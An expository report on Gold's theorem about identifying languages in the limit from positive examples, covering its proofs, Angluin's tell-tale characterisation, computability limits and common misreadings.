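# Gold's theorem on learning from positive examples, and what it implies for learning programs and intended rules

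## Gold's model of learning from examples

Gold's theorem is a result in the mathematical theory of learning that the American mathematician E. Mark Gold published in 1967. It concerns a learner who sees examples of what a rule allows but none of what it forbids. Gold proved that if the set of possible rules is rich enough, no method of guessing can guarantee that the learner will eventually settle on the right one. Linguists and psychologists have argued over the theorem for decades because children seem to learn their first language from roughly this kind of evidence. More recently, it has entered arguments about whether a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of writing, can infer from examples the rule a person has in mind.

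One person has a rule in mind and shows another person things that the rule allows, one at a time. When can the second person work out the rule? Shafer (2021) turns this question into a game with whole numbers in *Language Identification in the Limit*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes. The teacher thinks of a set of numbers and reveals that 6 belongs to it, and the learner guesses that the set contains only 6. When the teacher reveals 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and keeps that guess after seeing 60. The teacher then reveals 14, which is not a multiple of 6, so the learner guesses the even numbers. The teacher's next number, 1002, fits that guess too.

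The teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is right. Later examples will never contradict a right guess, but they will also never contradict a guess that is too large. For example, if the teacher's set contained only some of the even numbers, the guess "the even numbers" would be wrong but would fit every example. Most of the difficulty in Gold's model comes from guesses that are too large.

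### Where the model came from

Gold studied mathematics at Caltech and physics at Princeton, worked on physics problems for a company in Pasadena, and turned to mathematical research around 1963. He first set out the model in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1965 he wrote a more general study, *Limiting Recursion*, about problems that a procedure can solve by guessing endlessly, as long as every guess after some finite point is the same and correct. *Language Identification in the Limit*, published in *Information and Control* in May 1967, applies that idea of success to languages.

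Gold was motivated partly by the question of how children learn to speak. His stated aim was more technical. He wanted a precise model of the notion "able to speak a language" so that he could study how a machine might acquire that ability (quoted in Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles's 2007 survey, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). People cannot in general write down all the rules of a language they speak, so a machine has to learn the language from something less explicit, and Gold proposed examples.

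### The parts of the model

In Gold's model, a *language* is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed, finite alphabet. If the alphabet has only the letters a and b, for example, {a, bb} is a language with two members, and the set of all strings made of one or more copies of "ab" (ab, abab, ababab and so on) is an infinite language.

Gold's model covers much more than spelling, because the theorem requires only that the learner can tell items apart. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that a single item could include a sentence's structure, its meaning and a description of the situation in which somebody said it. A language can be the set of everything that some rule accepts, such as the even numbers or the valid dates in a calendar.

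The *class* is the set of candidate languages, and the *target* is the member of the class that produces the examples. For example, a class might contain the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on without end, and the target might be the multiples of 2. The learner's designer may know the whole class and use that knowledge, but the learner has to find out which member is the target.

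What the learner sees is a *text*: an endless list of positive examples in which every member of the target appears at least once and nothing else appears. For the target {a, bb}, a text might start a, bb, bb, a and then go on for ever with those two strings. The list a, a, a, … is not a text for that target, because bb never comes. Without this requirement the teacher could leave out a string permanently, and the learner would have no means of discovering that it belonged. Otherwise the teacher is free. The examples may come in any order, with any number of repetitions, and there need not be a computer program that could produce the list. (The empty language has no text at all, so it drops out of the discussion.)

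Gold also studied a richer source of information, which he called an informant. This report calls it a *labelled presentation*. It is an endless list of all possible strings, each marked as in or out of the target. For {a, bb}, the list could begin with a (in), b (out), aa (out), bb (in). Gold found that far larger classes are learnable from labelled presentations than from texts. But texts seemed a better model of how children learn language. In Shafer's example, a child will often hear "don't tickle me" but will rarely hear "don't giggle me" with a sign that it is ungrammatical.

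The *learner* is any function that takes the examples seen so far and returns a guess at the target. Nobody can write out an infinite language, so a guess has to be a finite description, such as a grammar or a program. Gold allowed two kinds of program as descriptions. A "tester" determines whether any given string is in the language, while a "generator" prints the members of the language one after another. Anyone with a tester can build a generator from it, but some languages have a generator and no tester. The definition allows a learner that ignores the examples or guesses a language that does not contain them.

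Gold considered only computable learners. A function is computable if some program, given any input, finishes after finitely many steps and returns the function's value. Some functions are not computable. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. Johnson's version of the theorem drops Gold's restriction and lets the learner be any function. This makes the impossibility result stronger, because if no function can do a task, no program can do it either.

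### Identification in the limit

A learner *identifies* a target *in the limit* if, whatever text for the target it receives, it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then gives the same correct guess for ever. It identifies a class if it does this for every language in the class. To put the condition in symbols, let C be the class, let M be the learner, and let M(x₁, …, xₙ) be its guess after the examples x₁ to xₙ. Then M identifies C in the limit from text when:

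*for every language L in C, and for every text x₁, x₂, x₃, … for L, there is a number N such that M(x₁, …, xₙ) = L for all n ≥ N.*

When the guesses are grammars or programs, Gold also required the learner to eventually settle on one. A learner that switches forever between two grammars for the correct language does not meet his condition.

In the definition, the number N comes after the text, so it may differ from text to text, and the definition sets no upper limit on it. For the class of multiples, for example, a learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of all the numbers so far. If the target is the multiples of k, then every example is a multiple of k, and so is the greatest common divisor. A text includes every member of the target, so k eventually appears, and from then on the greatest common divisor is k. A teacher who begins by showing 2k a million times delays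 success past the millionth guess but cannot prevent it.

This standard sets no deadline for the learner, which may make any finite number of mistakes and use any amount of memory or computation. But the learner's final guess must be exactly right, and it must reach that guess on every text, including those a teacher might design to hinder it.

### A learner that guesses only what it has seen

The simplest interesting learner always guesses that the target contains exactly the strings seen so far. Suppose the target is {ab, ba, aab} and the text begins as follows.

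| Step | Example | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | {ab} |
| 2 | ba | {ab, ba} |
| 3 | ba | {ab, ba} |
| 4 | ab | {ab, ba} |
| 5 | ba | {ab, ba} |
| 6 | aab | {ab, ba, aab} |
| 7 | ab | {ab, ba, aab} |

From step 6 the guess is right, and it never changes again, because no new string remains to appear.

The same thing happens with every finite target. Each member of the target first appears at some step, and since there are finitely many members, there is a last such step, N. From step N onwards, the strings seen so far are exactly the members of the target, so the guess is correct and does not change. One learner therefore identifies the whole class of finite languages, whatever their size.

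If the target is infinite, this learner fails on every text. After n examples its guess contains at most n strings, so the guess is never the target. It also never settles on a wrong answer, because new strings keep arriving and each one changes the guess.

Even when the learner succeeds, it does not find out that it has. In the table, its guess stayed the same but was wrong between steps 2 and 5, then stayed the same and was right from step 6 on. The learner cannot tell these situations apart from the examples, because the next string could always be one that the teacher has held back. Shafer compares this to science, where a hypothesis may fit every observation so far but is never confirmed as true. Lange and colleagues add that no algorithm can decide, in all cases, whether a learner has already reached its final guess.

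### Finite and fixed-time identification

Gold compared his standard with two stricter ones. In *finite identification*, the learner may see any number of examples, but it must eventually announce an answer, which must be correct. In *fixed-time identification*, the learner must be correct by a step set before the examples begin.

Some very small classes are enough to separate the three standards:

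- A class has two members, the even numbers and the odd numbers. One example settles the matter, so the learner can meet a deadline of one step.
- A class has the members {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The learner waits until a 2 or a 3 appears and then announces the answer, which gives finite identification. No deadline works, because the teacher can show 1 for as long as the deadline lasts.
- A class has the members {1} and {1, 2}. The learner guesses {1} until it sees a 2 and then switches for good, which is identification in the limit. If the target is {1}, though, the learner can never safely announce it, since any run of 1s, however long, could come before a 2.

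Johnson gives a general argument that no deadline of n steps works for a class in which two languages have an item in common. The learner is shown the common item n times. Whichever of the two languages it then guesses, the text can continue as a text for the other one, which makes the guess at the deadline wrong. The argument applies to every class except those whose languages never overlap, and few classes that anybody would want to learn are like that.

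The learner in the table identifies the class of all finite languages in the limit, but the class fails both stricter tests. Some of its languages overlap, so no learner can be sure of meeting a deadline. A learner that announced {ab, ba} after some number of examples could also be wrong, because the same examples could begin a text for {ab, ba, aab}. A learner that must know when to stop can do almost nothing with positive examples, so Gold had good reason to choose the weaker standard. This choice makes his negative result stronger too, because a class that no learner can identify in the limit also fails both stricter tests.

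### Why learnability belongs to classes

Any single language, such as English, is trivially learnable in Gold's sense, however intricate its grammar. A learner can guess that language at every step, whatever the examples. When that language is the target, the learner is correct from the first guess and never changes its guess. It learns nothing from the examples, because its designer supplied the answer.

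The notion is interesting only when one learner must handle several possible targets. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner identifies every language in it. Johnson stresses a consequence that writers on language acquisition have often missed. The theorem depends only on how the languages in the class relate to one another, in particular which are subsets of others, and not on how complicated each language is.

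A learner that identifies a class therefore also identifies every smaller class within it, so adding languages to a class can only make it harder to learn. The class of all finite languages is learnable from text, as the table's simple learner shows. Adding even one infinite language, whichever it is, makes the class *superfinite*, and Gold proved that no learner can identify a superfinite class from text.

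## The proof that positive examples are not enough

Gold's result about superfinite classes is Theorem I.8 of his 1967 article. It fits in one line:

*No learner identifies a superfinite class in the limit from text.*

Gold's own wording, which Johnson reprints in an appendix, is narrower in two ways. It concerns only texts that a computer program could produce, and it lets the learner guess with generators instead of testers. Both conditions make learning easier, because the learner faces fewer texts and a generator is easier to find than a tester. So if no learner can succeed on a class under these conditions, none can succeed when texts may be arbitrary or when every guess must be a tester.

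The finite languages are not essential. The trouble comes from a pattern in which languages contain one another, and Johnson states the result for any class with that pattern:

*Suppose a class contains an endless chain of languages L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, each of which has everything in the one before and something more. Suppose the class also contains their union L∞, whose members are exactly the items that occur somewhere in the chain. Then no learner identifies the class in the limit from text.*

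Johnson calls this pattern the Gold Property. In formal work on grammars, such as *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars*, L∞ is called a *limit point* of the class.

Gold's form of the theorem is a special case of the general form. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, derives it by listing the members of the infinite language as s₁, s₂, s₃, … and letting Lₙ contain the first n of them. Each Lₙ is finite, so a superfinite class contains it, and the union of all the Lₙ is the infinite language.

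The simplest chain consists of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. Its union is ℕ, the set of all positive integers. The class made up of these finite sets and ℕ is enough to show the whole proof.

### A text that defeats any learner

Take any learner at all, and imagine a teacher who knows exactly how it responds to examples and wants it to fail. Computer scientists call such a teacher an *adversary*. The adversary builds a text in stages:

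1. Show 1 over and over until the learner guesses {1}.
2. Show 2 over and over until the learner guesses {1, 2}.
3. Show 3 over and over until the learner guesses {1, 2, 3}, and continue in the same way with 4, 5 and every later number.

Either some stage goes on for ever or every stage ends.

Suppose stage n goes on forever. The examples are then some 1s, some 2s and so on up to n, with n repeated endlessly. This list is a text for {1, …, n}, because it contains every member of the set and nothing else. The stage would have ended if the learner had guessed {1, …, n}, so the learner never makes that guess during the stage and fails on the target {1, …, n}.

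Suppose instead that every stage ends. Then every positive integer appears in the list, so the list is a text for ℕ. But the learner guessed {1} at the end of stage 1, {1, 2} at the end of stage 2, and a different finite set at the end of every later stage. It therefore makes infinitely many wrong guesses and fails on the target ℕ.

No learner can avoid both outcomes. If it follows the adversary from each finite set to the next, it never stops changing its guess. If it stops following, for instance by settling on ℕ, the adversary stops adding new numbers and the learner is wrong about a finite set.

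The adversary can fairly leave the target open until it sees what the learner does, because the learner is a function. The same examples always produce the same guess, so anyone who knew the function could work out the entire text before showing the first example. That text is an ordinary list for an ordinary target, and a learner that identifies the class has to succeed on every such list. Johnson says in a footnote that talk of watching the learner is only a metaphorical way to describe which text will fool it.

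The same strategy works on chains whose languages are all infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use sets that contain every integer from some starting point upwards, such as {0, 1, 2, …}, {−1, 0, 1, …} and {−2, −1, 0, …}. The union of these sets is the set of all integers. In each stage, the adversary shows one new negative number and then counts upwards until the learner guesses the set that starts at that number. If the learner never makes this guess, the adversary keeps counting and produces a text for that set. If the learner makes it in every stage, the numbers shown together cover all the integers, and the learner has again made infinitely many wrong guesses.

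### Three learners that fail

The first case is a cautious learner, which always guesses the smallest set in the class that fits the examples. If the largest number so far is n, it guesses {1, …, n}. Against this learner, each stage lasts one step. The adversary shows 1 and the learner guesses {1}, then the adversary shows 2 and the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on. The resulting text is 1, 2, 3, 4, …, and its target is ℕ, which the learner never guesses.

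A bolder learner does the same for the first 100 examples and then guesses ℕ forever. The adversary shows the numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, and the learner guesses the matching finite set at each step. When the adversary shows 101, the learner switches to ℕ, so stage 101 never ends. The adversary keeps repeating 101, which makes the target {1, …, 101}, and the learner's guess stays wrong. A learner that waited for a million examples before switching to ℕ would fail in the same way.

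Johnson mentions a subtler strategy, in which a learner retreats to a smaller language after 1,000 examples without anything that only the larger language contains. On this class, such a learner could guess ℕ at first, switch to {1, …, n} whenever 1,000 examples in a row contain nothing above n, the largest number seen so far, and return to ℕ when a larger number appears. This learner treats the absence of larger numbers as evidence, and it identifies every finite set in the class. If the target is {1, …, n}, then n eventually appears, no larger number follows, and the learner settles permanently on {1, …, n}.

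The learner also succeeds on ℕ if the text is 1, 2, 3, 4, …, because nothing makes it retreat to a finite set. But the adversary can repeat each number until the learner retreats, and only then show the next one. The learner then switches between ℕ and a finite set for ever, even though the list is a valid text for ℕ.

### The proof by locking sequences

A shorter proof uses the idea of a *locking sequence*, which Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum introduced in 1975. A locking sequence for a language L and a particular learner is a finite list of members of L after which the learner guesses L and keeps guessing L as long as every further example comes from L.

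For example, the learner for multiples in the previous section guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far. Suppose the target is the even numbers. The list 4, 6 is a locking sequence, because its greatest common divisor is 2 and no further even number can change that. The list containing only 4 is not a locking sequence, because the learner guesses the multiples of 4 and would change its guess if it saw 6 next.

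The main step is the lemma that *if a learner identifies L in the limit, then there is a locking sequence for L and that learner.* Shafer proves it by contradiction. Suppose there is no locking sequence, so that after every finite list of members of L, some further members of L would make the learner change its guess. Take any text p₁, p₂, p₃, … for L. Show the learner p₁, then some members of L that make it change its guess, then p₂, then some members that make it change its guess again, and so on. The new list contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this text, so it does not identify L in the limit.

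There must therefore be some finite list after which no further members of L change the guess. That guess must be L. Otherwise, the adversary could extend the list to a full text for L, and the learner would be wrong forever.

Gold's theorem follows from the lemma. Suppose a learner identifies a superfinite class, and let L∞ be an infinite language in the class. By the lemma, there is a locking sequence for L∞. Let D be the set of strings that appear in it. D is finite, so the class contains D. Suppose the learner sees the locking sequence followed by its first string repeated forever. This list is a text for D, so the learner should eventually guess D. But every string in the list also belongs to L∞, so the learner keeps guessing L∞, which is infinite and therefore not D. The learner fails on D, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies the class.

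For the general form, the locking sequence contains only finitely many items, and each belongs to some language in the chain, so some Lₙ contains them all. The adversary presents the locking sequence and continues with a text for Lₙ, and the learner keeps guessing L∞.

For the bold learner above, any sequence of 101 positive integers is a locking sequence for ℕ. Even 101 copies of the number 1 will lock it, and it then fails if the target is {1}. The cautious learner never guesses ℕ, so it has no locking sequence for ℕ and fails when ℕ is the target. Shafer calls the bold learner's kind of mistake over-generalisation, meaning that the learner settles on a set that is too large and no later example contradicts it.

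### Does it help to ask for less?

Gold's standard requires the learner to be exactly right. Alves uses locking sequences to study a weaker standard, which requires only that the learner get closer and closer to the target. His analysis applies to any way of measuring the distance between two languages. For the chain of sets {1, …, n}, he shows that a learner can approach every target only if the distance between {1, …, n} and ℕ shrinks to zero as n grows.

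The reason is much the same as before. Some finite sample brings the learner close to ℕ, and the learner stays there as long as the later examples are positive integers. Every set {1, …, n} with n large enough contains that sample. If the target is one of these sets, the learner must end up close to it while staying close to ℕ, so the set must itself be close to ℕ.

Some measures of distance satisfy this condition. Alves gives one in which the distance between a finite language and the infinite one is 1 divided by the number of members they share. The set {1, …, 1000} is then 0.001 away from ℕ, and the cautious learner's guesses get arbitrarily close to ℕ. But the guess {1, …, 1000} is still wrong about every number above 1,000. Alves considers such measures irrelevant to how people learn language, because they count members and ignore the structure of the language.

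Another relaxation lets the learner make several guesses at once and requires only that, from some point on, at least one of them is always correct. With two guesses, a learner can handle the class made up of ℕ and every set {1, …, n} by always guessing both ℕ and the smallest set {1, …, n} that contains all the examples so far. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) proves that k guesses are enough exactly when the class can be split into k smaller classes, each learnable with one guess. Here the smaller classes are the finite sets and ℕ alone, which are each learnable with one guess even though their union is not. In the usual statistical theory of learning to sort items into two categories, by contrast, the union of finitely many learnable classes is always learnable.

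A growing chain together with its union is enough to make a class unlearnable, but it isn't necessary. Charikar and colleagues also give a class with no growing chain that no learner identifies with one guess. Its members are the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. The full set contains all the others, but none of those contains another. The adversary withholds one number and shows the others in a fixed order until the learner guesses the set without that number. It then shows the withheld number, chooses another that has not yet appeared, and repeats. If the learner never makes that guess in some round, the adversary withholds the number for good, and the learner fails to identify the set without it. Otherwise all the integers eventually appear, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

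Two guesses are enough for this class too, but not if we add every set that lacks exactly two integers. Charikar and colleagues proved that some classes cannot be learned with any fixed number of guesses.

### Which learners the theorem covers

What Gold proved has the following form:

*For every learner, there is a target in the class, and a text for that target, on which the learner fails.*

The order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" matters. Reversing them gives "there is a target in the class on which every learner fails", which is false because, for any single target, a learner that always guesses it will succeed. The three learners above also fail on different targets. The cautious one fails only on ℕ, which the bold one gets right on every text.

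Combining several strategies does not help the learner. If it runs all three of these learners and chooses among their guesses by some clever rule, the combination is still a function from examples to guesses, so the adversary can build a text for it too.

The proof uses only the fact that each guess depends on the examples so far. It therefore holds even if the learner remembers every example in order, computes for as long as it likes before each guess, or prefers simple, common or large languages. It also holds if the learner knows the adversary's strategy. If the learner recognises the pattern of 1s, then 2s, then 3s and concludes that the target is ℕ, the adversary introduces no number above 3, and the conclusion is wrong.

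The proof also works for learners that are not computable, provided the teacher may use any text. If the learner is a program, the adversary can be one too. It runs the learner on longer and longer lists until the learner makes the guess the adversary needs, so the resulting text is computable. Gold's theorem therefore holds for computable learners even when the teacher can use only computable texts.

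An uncomputable learner could succeed against a teacher restricted to texts that a program can produce. It would go through all the programs that print endless lists, find the first one whose output agrees with the examples so far, and guess the language that this program prints. Every program that doesn't print the text would eventually disagree with it, so the learner would settle on the first program that does. No computable learner can follow this method, because no program can identify exactly which programs print forever. To defeat the uncomputable learner, the teacher needs texts that no program can produce, and the definition of a text allows them.

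Gold found a related exception for computable learners when the teacher's texts all come from *primitive recursive* programs, in which the number of times each loop will run is known before the loop starts. A computer can list all such programs, so the search just described becomes computable. As Johnson reports, a learner that guesses with generators can then identify every language that has a generator. But a learner that must guess with testers still cannot identify superfinite classes, even with these texts.

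### Regular, context-free and decidable languages

Adding languages to a class never makes it easier to learn, so no learner can identify a class that contains a superfinite class from positive examples alone. This rules out most of the standard classes in the theory of computation.

| Class | Which languages belong to it | An infinite member |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Those that a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can recognise | ab, abab, ababab, … |
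| Context-free | Those with a grammar whose rules each replace a single symbol, whatever stands next to it | ab, aabb, aaabbb, … |
| Decidable | Those with a tester, a program that determines whether any given string belongs | All strings of a's whose length is a prime number |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, so it is enough to check the regular languages. Every finite language is regular, because a machine can have a separate path of states for each string in the language. Some infinite languages are regular too, as the table shows. The regular languages therefore form a superfinite class, and no learner can identify the regular, context-free or decidable languages from text.

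The chain of sets {1, …, n} gives the same result directly. If a string of n a's stands for the number n, the set {1, 2, 3} becomes {a, aa, aaa}, and ℕ becomes the set of all strings of one or more a's. All of these languages are regular, so the difficulty arises even for very simple languages over a one-letter alphabet.

Gold's article covers several classes between the context-free languages and the languages that have a generator, and the theorem shows in the same way that none of them is learnable from arbitrary text. Of the standard classes he compared, only the finite languages are learnable from such text.

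### Misreadings of the theorem

Johnson collected mistaken accounts of the theorem from books by psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists. Several trace the difficulty to features of individual languages. Terrence Deacon, in *The Symbolic Species* (1997), attributed Gold's result to the layered structure of sentences, which hides the rules of grammar from anyone who sees only the finished sentence. But the proof doesn't use such structure. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on have no hidden rules, and the class they form with ℕ is still unlearnable.

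As the previous section explained, only a class of languages can be unlearnable in Gold's sense. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues applied the term to a single language in 1996, when they wrote that sentences with relative clauses have features that may make a language unlearnable according to Gold.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in 2002 that there are too many possible grammars to choose from without information about which ones are wrong. Johnson replies that an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence, because one example then identifies the language. The chain of sets {1, …, n} supports his reply. The cautious learner can identify every set in this infinite class, but adding ℕ makes the class unlearnable, so the number of candidates cannot explain the difference.

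Gold's theorem applies to every learner, including those that prefer some hypotheses to others, but some writers took it to describe one particular learner. The psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff wrote that "Gold's learner was an unbiased learner", and the philosopher Fiona Cowie objected that children do not test every logically possible grammar against what they hear. On this reading, a learner with the right preferences might succeed, and Cowie proposed that general preferences, such as a preference for more general hypotheses, would make natural languages learnable. On the class containing ℕ and every set {1, …, n}, a learner with that preference always guesses ℕ, so it is wrong about every other set in the class. A bias can help only if it rules out some of the targets, and the learner then identifies a smaller class.

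Johnson suspects that this misreading comes from identification by enumeration, a method Gold used elsewhere in his article. The learner goes through the languages of a class in a fixed order and guesses the first one that fits all the data so far. Gold used this method to prove that certain classes are learnable, so its limitations do not affect the impossibility theorem. Even this kind of learner does not test every language. The classes are infinite, and a learner that had to reject each language in turn would never settle on one.

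Another objection is that Gold's learner sees only strings, without their meaning, context or grammatical structure. Noam Chomsky made a version of this objection in 1986 about later work based on Gold's model. Two grammars can produce the same strings but group the symbols differently, for example as [[aa]aa] and [a[aa]a], and a model based only on strings cannot distinguish them. Johnson answers that an item can include the brackets, or a description of the situation, and that the theorem then applies to sets of these richer items.

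His answer needs a qualification, because a class that is unlearnable from bare strings may become learnable when each example carries more information. The theorem still holds for these richer examples, but the extra information can change which languages overlap. If every sentence came with a label naming its grammar, no two languages would share an example, and the first one would identify the target.

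## Which classes can be learned from positive examples

Under Gold's theorem, a learner can still identify many large classes from text. One is the class of multiples from the first section, where the learner guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. The class contains infinitely many sets, each of them infinite, and any two overlap. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6 and the text begins as follows.

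| Step | Example | Greatest common divisor so far | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Multiples of 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | Multiples of 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | Multiples of 6 |
| 4 | 42 | 6 | Multiples of 6 |

The guess doesn't change after step 2, because every later example is a multiple of 6 and leaves the greatest common divisor at 6. As always in Gold's model, the learner can't determine that its guess is final, since the multiples of 3 also fit all four examples.

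This learner always guesses the smallest set in the class that contains the examples, because any such set also contains every multiple of their greatest common divisor. Its guess is therefore never too large. It also changes its guess only a few times, because each new divisor is a proper divisor of the one before. If it starts at 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, it can change at most three times, for example to 6, then 3, then 1. An adversary therefore cannot make it guess an endless series of growing sets, as one can with the sets {1, …, n}.

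### Tell-tales

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found the property that separates the learnable classes from the rest. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite part of L such that no other language in the class contains that part and is strictly smaller than L. In symbols, a finite set T ⊆ L is a tell-tale for L when:

*no language L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊂ L.*

For learners that may be any function, computable or not, her theorem takes the form that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, use:

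*Let L₁, L₂, L₃, … be a list of all the languages in a class. Some learner identifies the class in the limit from text if and only if every language in the class has a tell-tale.*

Such a list exists whenever every language in the class has a finite description.

In the class of multiples, {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The sets in the class that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. In general, {k} is a tell-tale for the multiples of k. If the multiples of j include k, then j divides k, so the multiples of j include every multiple of k.

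A language can have many tell-tales. The set {12, 18} is another one for the multiples of 6, because any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides 6. But {12} is not a tell-tale, because the multiples of 12 include 12 and are only some of the multiples of 6.

In the unlearnable class made up of ℕ and the sets {1, …, n}, each finite set is its own tell-tale, but ℕ has none. This is because any finite set of positive integers has a largest member n, so {1, …, n} contains that set and is a proper subset of ℕ.

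### Why the theorem holds

A learner that has seen a tell-tale for a language L can guess L without risk of overgeneralising, as *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars* explains. The target contains the tell-tale, so it cannot be a proper subset of L. If the target is not L, it must therefore have a member outside L. That member will eventually appear in the text, and the learner can then reject L.

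Every learnable class has tell-tales. A learner that identifies the class has a locking sequence for each language L in the class, which is a finite sequence of examples from L after which the learner keeps guessing L as long as every further example comes from L. The strings in that sequence form a tell-tale for L. If the class included a proper subset of L that contained all these strings, a text for that subset could start with the locking sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L and never identify the subset.

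For the other direction, let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be tell-tales for the languages on the list. After n examples, the learner looks through the first n languages and guesses the first one, Lⱼ, that meets two conditions:

- Lⱼ contains every example so far.
- The examples so far include every member of Tⱼ.

If no language meets both conditions, the learner makes an arbitrary guess.

Suppose the target first appears on the list as Lᵢ. The target always contains the examples, and its tell-tale eventually appears in the text, so from some point on it meets both conditions. The learner could then go wrong only by preferring an earlier language Lⱼ forever. Lⱼ would then contain the whole target, and the target would contain Tⱼ. By the definition of a tell-tale, the target could not be strictly smaller than Lⱼ, so the two would be equal. This is impossible because Lᵢ is the target's first appearance on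 the list.

This general method can be slower than one designed for a particular class. Suppose it uses the tell-tales {1}, {2}, {3} and so on for the sets of multiples, and the text begins 12, 18, 30, 42, 24, 6. Its first five guesses are arbitrary, and it guesses the multiples of 6 only at step 6, when 6 appears. The learner in the table reached the right answer at step 2.

### What a computable learner needs

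A learner that is a program has to find tell-tales, so their existence alone is not enough. Angluin's theorem for computable learners applies to classes where one program can determine, given any j and any string, whether the string belongs to Lⱼ. The regular languages and the context-free languages are two such classes. A computable learner can identify a class of this kind if and only if a single program, given any j, prints the members of a tell-tale for Lⱼ.

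The printing program need not indicate when it has finished. In the method Lange and colleagues describe, the learner runs the program for n steps after n examples and treats the output so far as the whole tell-tale. The learner may therefore guess Lⱼ too early and withdraw the guess when the program prints another member that has not yet appeared in the text. Because a tell-tale is finite, the program eventually prints all of it, and the proof then works as before.

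Conversely, anyone with a computable learner for the class can build the printing program. The program starts a list with one member of Lⱼ and searches for more members that would make the learner change its guess. Whenever it finds some, it adds them to the list, along with the next member of Lⱼ not yet listed. If this went on forever, the list would be a text for Lⱼ on which the learner never settled. The list therefore stops growing, and its members form a tell-tale.

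Angluin also proved that tell-tales can exist without any program being able to print them. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) accordingly distinguishes Angluin's condition "with existence" from her condition "with enumeration". Lange and colleagues give a later example. For each program k, the class contains the infinite language Lₖ, whose strings consist of k a's followed by any number of b's. It also contains smaller languages that depend on what program k does with the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on:

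- If the program halts on every input from 0 to j, the class contains the set of strings in Lₖ with at most j b's, plus one marker string from outside Lₖ.
- If j is the first input on which the program runs forever, the class contains the set of strings in Lₖ with at most j b's, without a marker.

Every Lₖ has a tell-tale. If program k halts on every input, all the smaller languages have markers, so none of them lies inside Lₖ and any single string from Lₖ is a tell-tale. If j is the first input on which program k runs forever, only one smaller language lies inside Lₖ, and the string with j + 1 b's is enough to exclude it.

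Suppose, however, that a program could print these tell-tales, and let m be the largest number of b's in the one for Lₖ. If program k runs forever on some input, the first such input must be smaller than m, because otherwise the smaller language without a marker would contain the whole tell-tale. Checking the inputs up to m would therefore be enough to determine whether program k halts on every input. But by a standard theorem, no program can determine which programs halt on every input, even if it is given the answer to every question about whether a particular program halts on a particular input. So no computable learner identifies this class, although an uncomputable one does.

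If tell-tales exist, a computable learner can always achieve a weaker kind of success. From some point on, every guess is a correct description of the target, but the learner may keep switching between different ones.

### Guessing the smallest language that fits

The learner for multiples always guesses the smallest language in the class that fits the examples. Robert Berwick, Kenneth Wexler and others writing on language acquisition proposed this as a general rule, called the *subset principle*. A learner that follows it never gets stuck on a guess that is too large. But the rule cannot make an unlearnable class learnable. On the class containing ℕ and the sets {1, …, n}, following it produces the cautious learner, which never guesses ℕ and so cannot learn it.

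The rule also assumes there is a smallest language that fits. Consider the class that contains, for each positive integer i, the set of all positive integers except i. After any finite number of examples, infinitely many of these sets still fit, and none contains another. A learner can still learn this class by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen.

Even when a smallest language exists, a program may be unable to find it in time. Steffen Lange and Thomas Zeugmann proved this with another class built from the languages Lₖ. If program k halts after s steps when given the number k as input, then for every m from 1 to s, the class contains the set of strings in Lₖ with at most m b's. If the program never halts, the class contains only Lₖ for that k.

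A computable learner can identify this class by running program k alongside the examples. It guesses Lₖ while the program runs. If the program halts, it switches to the smallest of the finitely many languages that fit the examples. If Lₖ was too large, this switch corrects the guess without needing an example that contradicts it.

Any computable learner for this class must sometimes risk guessing too large a language, because a learner that never did so could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To test whether program k halts, we could show the learner the strings with no b's, one b, two b's and so on, until its guess includes every string shown so far and the next one. If the longest string shown has m b's, then the set of strings with at most m b's cannot be in the class, because the learner's guess would be too large for it. Program k therefore either halts in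 fewer than m steps or never halts, so running it for m steps shows which.

### Finite thickness and finite elasticity

Finding a tell-tale for every language in a class can be difficult, so researchers look for simpler properties that guarantee learnability. Angluin proposed *finite thickness*, which means that each string belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. The class of multiples has this property; for example, the number 12 belongs only to the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.

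Finite thickness makes tell-tales easy to construct. Choose any string in L. Only finitely many languages in the class contain it, and some of these may be proper subsets of L. For each of those, add one string from L that the subset lacks. The resulting set is finite, and no proper subset of L in the class contains it.

Finite thickness also suggests a way to learn. Lange and colleagues describe a learner that lists the languages containing the first example, removes any that later examples contradict, and guesses the set of strings that all the remaining languages share. After the examples 12 and 18, only the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6 remain, and the numbers they share are the multiples of 6. On this class, the method gives the same guesses as taking the greatest common divisor of the examples. It works on any class of finite thickness for which a program can compute the initial list,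 and the learner has to remember only its current list, not past examples.

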